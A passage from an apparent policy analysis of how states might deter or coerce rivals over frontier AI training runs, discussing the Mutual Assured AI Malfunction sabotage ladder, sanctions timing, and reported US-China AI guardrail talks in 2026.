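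They might instead demand a copy of the finished model. The violator would keep its own, and the recipients could test whether theirs performed as well as the one the violator was using. The demand would still be compellent, and a model held by several governments would be easier to steal. But the violator could deliver a copy, and doing so would reduce its lead without a new training run. No proposal discussed here includes this step, so nobody has worked out how a government would check that it had received the best version.

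Limiting the number of chips that run the finished model is probably safer. It would slow whatever the violator does with its lead while the others decide whether they need to catch up.

### How AI deterrence proposals treat a finished model

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will try to stop a rival's most dangerous AI projects before they are complete. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, because it would threaten their survival if it succeeded or if it lost control of its system.

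"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of responses to a rival's AI project. The lowest rung is spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the model turns out badly. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities and threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper says it is describing incentives that states already have, not advocating attacks.

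Almost all of this concerns unfinished projects. A saboteur can ruin a training run while it is under way, but once it finishes, the violator can keep copies of the weights anywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues consider publicly released weights impossible to recall. They also want states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that only serve consumers, so that everyday use of finished models does not invite attack. Their approach therefore supports directing the threat mainly at the next run.

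Sabotage can stop a training run directly, whereas sanctions have to persuade a government to stop it. Iran signed its interim deal 22 months after the European Union announced its oil embargo, while the hypothetical training run takes 58 days. Sanctions could not change the violator's mind in that time unless it already expected them to hurt. They therefore work mainly as a threat made before the run begins. If the threat fails, the coercer can only punish another completed violation.

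A coercer could keep sabotage in reserve in case the run starts anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably want this, since they call a voluntary moratorium without verification "toothless" and argue that states will break treaties not backed by a threat of force. The nuclear cases only partly support them. Iran kept to its 2013 freeze while inspectors watched and sanctions relief arrived in instalments, although an Israeli or American strike remained possible.

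*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence through threats of sabotage promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper also argues that deterrence would slow AI progress on both sides but could not plausibly stop it for good. A government that threatens to wreck its rival's next training run should expect the same threat against its own. A mutual halt is fairer and perhaps easier to accept, but it would let the violator keep its lead.

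Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. A violator might accept inspectors if the alternative was a rival guessing, from satellite photographs, which of its data centres to attack. Inspections would help even a coercer that never used force, because a threat of sanctions would be more believable if the violator expected other states to notice its next training run in time.

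### American-Chinese talks in late 2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had not agreed to limit AI training, but had agreed to keep talking. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the U.S. and China notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. On September 24, China's commerce ministry said the countries had held their first dialogue on AI. The same day, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI should always remain under human control. China's account of the meeting, reported in *'Always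 under human control'* (Stan, 2026), said the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse.

The summit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. In their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise only to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither government had agreed to forbid any training runs, so a forbidden run could not be one of those incidents.

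Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. A ban on training runs would have to be much more precise, with a limit, a way to count computation and a baseline for what each side already had.

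The channel could still be useful if the two governments agreed on a limit. A coercer could use it to deliver its demand in private, and a violator that quietly cancelled its next run would lose less face. At the United Nations in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with commitments that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways to verify them. That would give governments some practice checking each other before they tried to enforce a limit on training.

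Trade gives each government a way to pressure the other and a reason for caution. In Shenzhen the leaders discussed roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions and agreed to maintain a trade truce that was due to expire in January. If either side imposed heavy sanctions over a training run, it would put those gains at risk, and in that situation K rises from 25 to 35.

China would probably value advanced chips more than any other reward. Roytburg lists looser American controls on chip exports among Xi's main requests in September, but the United States tightened the controls just before the November meeting. Washington could offer to relax them in return for a halt. Because advanced chips would also make the next training run easier, Washington would do better to offer chips with connections fast enough to run finished models but too slow to train large new ones.
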